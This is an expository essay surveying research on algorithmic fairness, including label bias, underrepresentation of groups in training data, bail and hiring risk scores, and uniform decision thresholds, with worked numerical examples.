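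Bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, illustrate all five traps. A developer may equalise a risk score's errors across groups without finding out how judges respond to the score (the framing trap), or reuse one court's tool in another court with different laws and customs (portability). A mathematical definition of fairness cannot capture whether a defendant had a real chance to contest the decision (formalism). Introducing a score may change how judges behave, for example by leading them to focus more on risk than on a defendant's family or job (the ripple effect). The developer may also never ask whether the court needs a prediction at all (solutionism).

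Ben Green (2022) develops a similar argument into a proposal in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Green calls the usual approach "formal" algorithmic fairness because it examines one decision procedure in isolation. A "substantive" approach would also examine which social conditions make one group score worse and why a bad score does so much harm. In the bail example, a court could detain fewer people before trial or help defendants attend their hearings. Those changes reduce the harm from a wrong score for any group, without requiring agreement on the best fairness formula.

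Kusner and Loftus, who generally favour technical methods, accept part of this argument. They suggest two warning signs that an algorithm is the wrong remedy, which are when a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly all the available information, or when earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. In such cases, they write, an algorithm would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change."

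The structural critique is persuasive about the problems a better model would not fix. A perfect measure of illness would have put the right patients into the care programme, but it would not have given other Black patients the ordinary care they were missing. The critique is less helpful to someone who has to allocate a fixed number of places now. A hospital with room for 3% of its patients in such a programme has to choose them somehow, and if it doesn't use a model, it will have to use another method that may have the same bias or a worse one.

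### The costs of collecting more data

Proponents of the missing-data view recommend gathering more information about people whom AI systems serve badly. The disability-rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that this may not work for disabled people and could harm them.

One objection is that even a representative dataset may represent disabled people poorly. The UN disability convention treats disability as the result of an interaction between an impairment and barriers in a person's surroundings. A wheelchair user may face no obstacle in one office but be unable to enter another. Datasets often record a medical condition instead, which is only a proxy for disability. Disability also covers many small and very different groups. If a condition affects one person in 2,000, a representative dataset of 10,000 people will contain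 about five who have it. A developer who wants 100 examples needs data on about 200,000 people, or has to seek out people with the condition. Even with those examples, a model may treat people with the condition as outliers.

People with unusual records are also easier to identify. Duell-Piening cites research showing that outsiders can sometimes extract personal data from trained models, and unusual records may be at greater risk. Removing names may not help if a few linked facts, such as a person's migration background, sexual orientation and disability, single out one person.

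Consent is also a concern, because a service might require people to disclose a disability even when it does not need the information, and someone with no alternative provider cannot easily refuse. Disabled people may have good reasons to keep this private. Duell-Piening worries that changes to European rules reward companies for collecting more sensitive data, while the evidence that collecting it reduces bias against disabled people remains poor.

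These objections do not apply equally to every use of the data. Without some record of who is disabled, nobody can measure how often a system fails disabled people. Duell-Piening acknowledges that the committee overseeing the UN convention has mainly supported collecting disability data as a way to tackle discrimination. A small test set from informed volunteers would expose far fewer people than a training set built from everyone's records. But five volunteers with a rare condition could reveal only the most obvious failures. For groups that small, Duell-Piening points to a proposal to adapt systems to individual users instead of classifying them. Speech software, for example, could be adapted to one person's voice without first classifying that person.

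### When a better label exists

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from the hospital case that "label biases are fixable". They removed most of the measured bias by choosing a different outcome to predict, without changing the training method. This is a strong reply to the claim that models trained on an unequal society's records must reproduce its inequalities. The records understated Black patients' needs in dollars, but they also contained diagnoses and test results that reflected those needs more accurately.

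The remedy depends on a second record that is closer to the outcome the model is meant to predict and less affected by the same unequal treatment. Even the hospital's new label was imperfect, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with less access to care may be sicker than their files show. Employers can replace supervisors' ratings with a test of the work itself in some jobs, but where success depends on teamwork or judgment, colleagues' opinions may be the only evidence. Police have no complete list of offences to use in place of arrests. Victim surveys can show that arrests misstate how common a crime is, but they rarely identify the offender, so they can't supply a correct label for each person.

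Changing the label also doesn't help when the label is already correct. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a disabled borrower who struggles to repay a loan because employers discriminate against disabled applicants. The borrower did default and the lender lost money, so the data contains no error to correct. Better repayment data would only help a model predict the disadvantage more precisely. The lender could instead accept more losses in order to lend to such borrowers, or a government could guarantee their loans or act against the employers.

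## The view that prediction can be fairer than human judgment

If a lender or court stops using a biased model, loan officers or judges rely on their own judgment instead. Defenders of prediction therefore favour a model that treats applicants or defendants more fairly than human decision-makers do, even if it is far from ideal. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) uses the example of the justice system, where human decisions are often inconsistent or mistaken.

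### Same application, different name

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, provide the best measure of the human baseline in hiring. They sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They planned to send eight applications per job, four with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white ones. Because they assigned the names at random, a systematic difference in replies must come from how employers reacted to the names.

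Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, yet the experiment is direct evidence that some employers treated applicants worse because of their names. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but only because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women.

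The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating, and expected about one in twenty of those identifications to be wrong. These large employers may be less biased than most. An earlier review of US experiments, which Kline and colleagues cite, found that white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, compared with 9% in this study.

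The applications went through company websites, where software may have screened some of them, so the baseline may not be purely human. But the gaps varied little between the vendors that run those websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why firms differ. Firms that contacted applicants from a central office had much smaller gaps, which suggests that local managers' discretion contributes to them.

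Researchers needed tens of thousands of applications to find a gap of two percentage points in human decisions. An auditor with access to a hiring model could submit one application under two names and see immediately whether the score changed. That would not rule out subtler proxies, but the auditor could rerun the model as often as necessary, which is not possible with a human manager. Vendors rarely give outsiders such access. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from one vendor, pymetrics, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test.

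### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with judges on the same cases. Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers had data on about 760,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013, and trained a model to predict missed court dates from the current charge and the defendant's prior record and age, but not race.

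Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% missed a court date and 63% were arrested again.

The researchers then simulated a rule that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. If the rule jailed as many people as the judges had, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. If it allowed as many missed court dates as the judges had, it would jail 41.9% fewer people.

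Ranking defendants by risk alone would not have narrowed the racial gap in jailing. Black and Hispanic defendants, who were 82% of all defendants, would have made up about 90% of the people in jail, compared with 89% under the judges' decisions. A version that released the same share of every racial group would still have reduced missed court dates by 23%. Equal release rates would have given up little of the benefit of better prediction, but the court would have had to choose to require them.

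### Outcomes that nobody observes

The simulation has to assume what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases the 50 whose families came to court. Ten of those released miss their court date, so a model trained on released defendants estimates a risk of 20% for anyone with that record. If 20 of the 50 who were jailed would have missed theirs, the true risk for the whole group is 30%, and the judge had information that was missing from the model's data. Lenders face the same problem with applicants they refused.

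Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem. New York's courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour after release was on record. The model then selected additional defendants from this group to jail, until the overall jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. The model's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices.

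This comparison requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it tests only a policy that jails more people than the lenient judges did. Cutting the number of people in jail by 41.9% would mean releasing defendants whom judges had detained, so that estimate assumes they would behave like released defendants with the same predicted risk.

### Mortgages with and without a loan officer

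Lending offers evidence from algorithms already in use. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) studies US mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take over the risk of default. The companies charge the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Because the lender bears no credit risk and the fee is the same for borrowers in the same bracket on both measures, a difference in those borrowers' interest rates can't be compensation for credit risk.

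Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 basis points more on refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, the larger gap costs almost $200 a year. The gap was about 40% smaller at FinTech lenders, which take applications online and process them by algorithm, than at face-to-face lenders. The researchers also found no discrimination in FinTech lenders' approvals, whereas they estimated that lenders across the market rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015.

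The published version of the study is less favourable to algorithms. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) report that FinTech lenders' gaps in interest rates were similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. They estimate that minority borrowers across the market pay more than $450 million extra a year.

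An algorithm can approve loans evenly and still price them unevenly, because the lender has a different aim in each decision. A lender loses money by refusing a creditworthy applicant, so accurate prediction pushes it towards fair approvals. When it sets prices, it makes money by charging as much as a borrower will accept. If members of a group compare fewer offers, or live where few lenders compete, a profitable algorithm may charge them more even without any information about race. The comparison between lenders is weaker evidence than an experiment, because borrowers choose where to apply.

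### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

In medicine, even a human standard that experts apply consistently may suit one group better than another. Radiologists use a standard scale to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and one explanation was that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, tested this on 4,172 patients, using 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one point in time. Black patients had severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for patients overall. On a 100-point pain scale, the average gap between Black patients and the rest was 10.6 points. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the patient's reported pain from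 the X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade.

Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (about 1 of the 10.6 points), while the network's predictions accounted for 43% (about 4.6 points). Since the network used only the image, this suggests that much of the unexplained pain came from knee damage that the standard scale does not measure. The grade also influences who gets a knee replacement. Among patients in severe pain, replacing the radiologists' grades with the network's would roughly double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery.

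The choice of label made this possible, because the same network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have learned to miss the same damage. The network also explained less of the racial gap when it was trained on a less diverse group of patients. But the study compared two ways of measuring severity, so it cannot establish that patients would do better if surgeons relied on the new one. More than half of the gap also remained unexplained.

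### One threshold for everyone

An institution with good risk estimates still has to decide how to use them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone.

Their reasoning starts from costs and benefits. Let $r$ be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, $b$ the benefit of preventing that crime, and $c$ the cost of detaining someone. Detention has an expected benefit of $rb$, so it is worthwhile when

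$$rb \geq c, \quad \text{or} \quad r \geq \frac{c}{b}.$$

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the court should detain anyone with at least a 50% risk of committing a crime if released, regardless of their group. A court that used a threshold of 40% for one group and 60% for another would jail some people while releasing others who were more dangerous.

Accurate risk estimates sometimes require using a protected attribute, such as sex. In Broward County, Florida, women who scored seven on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A court that applied one cutoff to those scores would detain some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women.

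A single threshold usually gives groups different error rates. This can happen even when two groups have the same average risk, as *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) illustrates with two hypothetical populations. In the invented example below, the court knows each defendant's risk accurately and detains anyone whose risk is 50% or higher. Each group has 1,000 defendants.

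| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 people at 10% risk | 800 people at 20% risk |
| Detained | 400 people at 60% risk | 200 people at 70% risk |
| **Base rate** (would offend if released) | 30% | 30% |
| Detained, would not have offended | 160 of 700 | 60 of 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 23% | 9% |
| Released, would offend | 60 of 300 | 160 of 300 |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 53% |

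The court has treated equally risky people alike, yet defendants who would not offend are more than twice as likely to go to jail if they are in group C than if they are in group D. The court could bring group C's false positive rate down to group D's by releasing 250 people with a 60% risk, 150 of whom would offend. If it raised group D's rate instead, it would have to detain 125 people with a 20% risk to prevent 25 offences.

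Corbett-Davies and Goel made a similar calculation for real defendants in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If 25% is the best threshold for everyone, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures, but its explanation that white defendants would face too strict a standard makes sense only in this order.) Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this would harm both groups, because the court would jail white defendants who posed little risk, and Black neighbourhoods would suffer most of the crimes committed by the riskier Black defendants it released.

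Unequal error rates might still be a useful warning that the model lacks information about one group. In the table, the model cannot distinguish the 160 future offenders whom the court released in group D from 640 harmless people, but better data might separate them. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that the spread of risk estimates depends on which features a developer collects, but they doubt that false positive rates are a good guide to the quality of the data. When they deliberately made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate, the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only once the estimates ranked a future reoffender above a non-reoffender just 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

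The argument for one threshold also assumes that a mistake does equal harm whoever suffers it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical defence of uniform thresholds, accepts different thresholds if wrongful detention does more harm to members of one group, but not merely because the groups have different base rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel add cases in which a decision affects other people, such as university admissions, where a diverse class may benefit every student. In a longer version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that a university should choose an admissions policy by the results it produces. They show that formal fairness rules can produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than one selected with those goals in mind.

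A more serious difficulty is that the threshold applies to whatever the model predicts. In the earlier example, two districts have equal offending, but police arrest twice as many offenders in one of them. A court that applied one threshold to the risk of arrest would be twice as strict towards offending in that district. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead. They also warn that a bank that scored applicants only by postcode could refuse creditworthy people in poor areas, even if it applied one threshold to everyone.

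### What judges do with a score

In the bail simulation, the model's ranking determined who was released. Real courts usually show the score to a judge, who can overrule it.

In 2011 Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Part of the difference arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more closely. But individual judges also treated Black and white defendants differently at the same risk level.

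Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia. After the state introduced risk scores, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges remained lenient towards young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk. Their leniency may have been justified, since courts have long considered young people less blameworthy and a score that predicts reoffending does not measure blame. Studies that evaluate judges only on how well they predict reoffending may therefore exaggerate their mistakes.

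Scores can also change which group judges treat more harshly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, with or without an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Adding the estimate reduced the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for poorer defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. A gap of about 14 percentage points against affluent defendants became one of about 17 points against poorer ones. Judges may behave differently in real cases, but the Kentucky results show that uneven responses occur there too.

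The usual reason for letting judges overrule a model is that they may have information it lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on bail decisions. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so banning overrides would discard some useful judgment. A court could instead track each judge's overrides and restrict them for judges who do worse, although it would not know what detained defendants would have done if released.

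Removing a protected attribute from the model may not help if the person reading the score is biased. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in a formal model that leaving out group information can fail to reduce disparities in the final decisions, and can even increase them. Someone who underestimates women may mark down a woman's score if the model ignored sex, but has less reason to do so if the model already took sex into account. In their laboratory experiment, predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions.

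## Whether missing people or wrong labels matter more

If missing people cause most of the gap between groups, removing more members of the underrepresented group from the training data should widen it. If the main problem is records biased against a group, corrupting the group's labels should do more damage than removing its members. Researchers have tested both predictions by deliberately damaging datasets.

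### Removing people and flipping labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets popular in fairness research. They used one of them, a set of US census records called Adult, twice, grouping people first by sex and then by marital status, which made eight settings in total. In each setting, they removed 0, 20, 80 or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Separately, they flipped 0, 20, 80 or 100% of the group's positive labels to negative, for example from "good credit risk" to "bad". They trained each model ten times and tested it on unaltered records.

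The table gives the equal-opportunity gap. A gap of 0.08 means that the model misses people who have the positive outcome 8 percentage points more often in the disadvantaged group than in the advantaged group.

| Setting | Unaltered | 80% removed | All removed | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex (Adult) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Income, by marital status (Adult) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
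| No reoffence, by race (COMPAS) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Low local crime, by race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Good credit, by age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest disease, by sex (NIH X-rays) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin tumours, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the group did not significantly change the gap in any setting. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in two settings, income by sex and chest X-rays. Flipping only 20% of the labels widened it significantly in four: both income settings, the X-rays and the skin photographs.

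Two odd results show that the gap can be misleading. In the marital-status setting, leaving out all the unmarried people narrowed the gap. About 45% of the married people in the data earn over $50,000, compared with 7% of the unmarried, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often and correctly identifies more of the unmarried high earners. In the COMPAS setting, flipping every label narrowed the gap slightly, but only because the model became nearly useless for everyone. The share of non-reoffenders it correctly identified fell from 85% to 22% among white defendants and from 68% to 7% among Black defendants.

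The comparison also depends on how many labels are flipped and how many people are missing. Nobody knows whether a 20% flip rate is as common in real records as an 80% shortfall of people, and flips that all go against one group are the most harmful kind of error. The test labels were unaltered but not necessarily correct. The COMPAS labels record rearrest, so the experiment can't detect harm from label bias already in the data.

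### Why proxies make wrong labels worse

Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain income would repay a loan, in both group A and group B, and a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 50%. If 20% of group B's repayments are wrongly recorded as defaults, the group's recorded repayment rate falls to 48%. A model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps by postcode, will reject these applicants from group B and approve those from group A. A model that can't tell them apart will predict the pooled rate for everyone, which is 54% if the groups are the same size, and approve them all. If 80% of group B's repayments are recorded as defaults, the pooled rate falls to 36% and the second model rejects all of these applicants, which does a lot of harm but creates no gap in approval rates between the groups.

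If the lender leaves group B out of the training data, the model learns the correct 60% from group A and applies it to both groups. Including people with wrong labels can therefore be worse for them than leaving them out.

Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of the proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 for the X-rays, local crime and both income settings, where flipping every label produced the four largest gaps. It was below 0.7 for COMPAS and employment, which had the two smallest gaps. When the researchers deleted the features most closely tied to sex from the income data, flipped labels widened the gap less.

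Their evidence that omission can be the better choice is weaker. With 20% of labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight settings, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation only in the marital-status setting. In that setting, omission had narrowed the gap even with correct labels. The researchers urge readers not to treat the results as a reason to neglect inclusion.

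A mammogram experiment supports the proxy explanation. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue. They mislabelled 30% of the patients in one density category as having less dense tissue, but only in images from one manufacturer's machines. A model can identify the manufacturer perfectly from the image. When the errors affected Fujifilm machines, which supplied 2.7% of the images, the share of dense cases the model found fell from 92% to 75% on those machines and hardly changed on the others. When the researchers introduced the same kind of error in a randomly chosen third of the images, which no model could pick out, the model did no worse on that third than on the rest.

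The effect of wrong labels also depends on how the threshold is set. When the errors affected Hologic machines, which produced 89% of the images, the model still found 90% of their dense cases if the researchers set the threshold using correct labels. It found only 52% if they used labels containing the same errors. A modest set of carefully checked labels could therefore prevent most of that loss. It would not have raised the 75% figure for Fujifilm patients, because the researchers had already used correct labels to set that threshold.

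### X-rays of men and women

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020), the best-known experiment on the other side, also used chest X-rays. It varied the share of women in the training set while holding constant the set's size (48,568 images) and the number of cases of each disease. The experiment was repeated with 20 random splits of the data, measuring how well the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training set, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

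Ceccon and colleagues used the same X-ray archive, and their results conflict with these less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. When they removed all the women from the training data, the share of disease the model caught fell from 44% to 39% in women and from 46% to 45% in men. When they instead flipped 20% of the women's positive labels, the share caught in women was 40%, so erasing a fifth of their diagnoses hurt women about as much as leaving them out. The gap between women and men was larger with flipped labels mainly because the men's figure happened to rise to 49%.

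Later imaging studies found that the sex ratio in training data explains only part of the difference in model performance between men and women. According to *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), models detected collapsed lungs better in men on that archive whatever the share of women in training, but better in women on another archive, CheXpert. If imbalance were the only cause, models would always perform better for the sex that made up most of the training data.

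*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers an explanation other than missing women or wrong labels. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Drains were not equally common in men and women. When the researchers tested on men and women with equal rates of drains, the difference in performance between them was no longer significant. Adding more X-rays of women with the same pattern of drains would not remove that shortcut.

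Results for other groups are just as uneven. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets* (2026), Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues trained models to detect enlarged hearts using only patients under 60, only older patients, or both. With 100 positive examples, training on either age group alone gave better results than training on both, even though the test patients were of all ages. With 500, neither single-age set had a significant advantage. The error margins account for the choice of test patients but not for random variation between training runs, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025), a model trained only on white women segmented one brain structure most accurately in Black women.

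### Three parts of a group's error

The method of Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, helps to separate these cases. They divide each group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g.$$

Noise, $N_g$, is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. Bias, $B_g$, in the purely statistical sense used here, is the error that arises because the chosen type of model can't express the best rule. Variance, $V_g$, is the error that comes from which records happened to end up in the training set. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

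Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of group A (6 points from noise, 1 from bias and 3 from variance) and 22% of group B (8 from noise, 5 from bias and 9 from variance). More records from group B can remove at most the 9 points of variance. Removing the 5 points of bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing the 8 points of noise requires new features that are more informative about group B.

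In census data like the Adult dataset, the difference between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Chen and colleagues estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. They also found that, among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. A feature that divides managerial jobs more finely might distinguish the women it missed.

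In a second test, which predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' notes, predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 71%. When predicting book ratings, by contrast, the researchers concluded that collecting more reviews of books by women might completely close the gap in accuracy with books by men.

None of these remedies corrects a wrong label, because all three parts measure error against the recorded outcome. Chen and colleagues explicitly set label bias aside. The hospital algorithm that used costs as a stand-in for illness could have scored well on all three parts. Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that they often can't estimate noise and bias directly, because both are defined by comparison with a best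 possible rule that nobody has.

### How many records a group needs

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how a group's error depends on its own number of records, $n_g$, and on the total, $n$:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + c_g.$$

The first term shrinks only with more records from the group itself, the second shrinks with more records from any group, and $c_g$ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

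In one of their examples, two groups share the same relationship between features and outcome but have different starting levels, as when experience raises pay equally in two regions with different average wages. Records from either group help to estimate the shared relationship, but only a group's own records help to estimate its level. Estimating that level from $n_g$ records adds error equal to about $1/n_g$ of the unavoidable error. This is 0.1% with 1,000 records and 0.5% with 200, so removing 80% of the group's records hardly affects accuracy. With no records, the model has to use the other group's level, which may be badly wrong.

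This fits the result for income by sex. Removing 80% of the women still left well over a thousand of them, and the gap widened only when the last ones were removed. One possible reason, which Ceccon and colleagues did not test, is that the census records list "wife" as a household role, and a model trained only on men has almost no way to learn what that role implies about income.

When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, the balance between the terms varied a lot. When the task was to tell whether a photograph showed something that travels by air or by land, training on vehicles barely helped a model classify animals. For the census data, the total number of records mattered more than the number from each sex.

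Under the formula, the best training set need not mirror the population. If the groups differ only in size and $p_g = 1$, total error is lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to the square root of its population share. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then supply 25% of the records, even if the developer cares only about total error. In practice the best mix is hard to find. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to plan a collection of 40,000, and the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

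### When the mix matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict when a group's share will matter. They trained a model to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. They then retrained its last layer on datasets of a fixed size, varying each group's share from 0 to 100%. The share of red digits made almost no difference, because an odd digit has the same shape in any colour. The share of digits under five made a large difference, because a model trained on 7s and 9s but no 3s can't easily infer that a 3 is odd.

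They explain the pattern by how differently the model represents the two groups internally. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the groups' representations among cases with the same label, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If two versions of the model differ only in the mix of groups used to retrain the last layer, they prove that the accuracy for either group changes by at most

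$$2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and the same overall accuracy, changing the mix can shift a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

In real images, the mix of training data mattered most for technical differences, such as image source or camera view. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data included none of them. For two large X-ray models, balancing the data by camera view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. But both models had already been trained on over a million images, which probably included any group missing from the retraining data. The effects were up to ten times as large in models trained from scratch.

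The experiment also suggests that lower accuracy for a group isn't enough to show that the training data included too few of its members. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model was most accurate for patients aged 40 to 64 and less accurate for younger and older patients, who were less represented. A shortage of data could explain that pattern. But on another X-ray archive, Alloula and colleagues found that results for older patients were equally accurate whether or not the retraining data included any of them, so older patients may be harder to diagnose.

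The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a model may represent two groups very differently and still apply one rule successfully to both. Ceccon and colleagues' models could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, yet removing all the women widened the gap by only 5 points. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the experiments. Missing people matter when the correct rule differs between groups, as in the two-cutoff example, or when a group has features that the model has not learned to recognise, as may have happened with the faces in *Gender Shades*. When one rule fits everyone, the majority's records can substitute for the minority's. Wrong labels can do damage in either case, and a model that can tell the groups apart will concentrate it on the mislabelled group.

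### When more data makes things worse

The records in these experiments mostly came from a single source. In practice, a hospital that wants more records from some group of patients often has to get them from another hospital, with different equipment and patients. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes a trade-off between the benefit of a larger sample and the harm from distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the people or conditions in the training data and those where the model is used.

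In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a second hospital's chest X-rays to the training data and tested the model on patients from both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital. In 43% of 108 comparisons, the lowest accuracy among these four groups fell, even though the added data came from one of the test hospitals. The model was probably using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, and a model can recognise the hospital from traces in the image, so it learns to predict pneumonia more often for the hospital where it is more common. It then misses sick patients at the other hospital and raises false alarms at the first. In 37 of the 47 cases where accuracy fell, the pattern of errors matched this explanation.

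Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tried the same thing with intensive-care records grouped by ethnicity. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added as many as 1,000 more from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy for white and Black patients, but nearly all of them reduced it for patients in the "other" category. Neither a larger share of the data for a group nor a closer match between the two hospitals' patients reliably predicted whether that group would benefit.

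A better guide was the gap between the share of a group that the model predicted to have the outcome and the share that had it. Part of the link between this gap and the model's errors is arithmetic, since a model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when only 10% have it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. Checking the gap is still useful to a developer, because adding patients with a different base rate can pull the predictions away from the group's true rate.

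### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap in working systems comes from missing people and how much from wrong labels. Experiments that flip labels artificially can't settle this, because the researchers choose how many to flip. A better experiment would use records with two labels each, one entered by the institution and one from a more reliable source. For chest X-rays, the first could be the diagnosis that software extracted from the radiologist's report, as in the NIH archive, and the second could be the result of a later CT scan.

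Researchers could then draw random training sets of a fixed size, varying the number of people from the disadvantaged group from zero to several thousand and the share of labels taken from the better source. They would test every model only on the reliable labels, and report each group's errors as well as the gap between groups. The tests would need to include models trained from scratch and at least one task where the groups probably need different rules, such as recognising speech in different accents. If 1,000 new records cost as much as 1,000 rechecked labels, the results would show which purchase helps the disadvantaged group more.

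Such an experiment is feasible in much of medicine and in speech recognition. It is much harder with arrest data, because researchers have no better label to check arrests against.

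## Whether AI systems widen gaps or only repeat them

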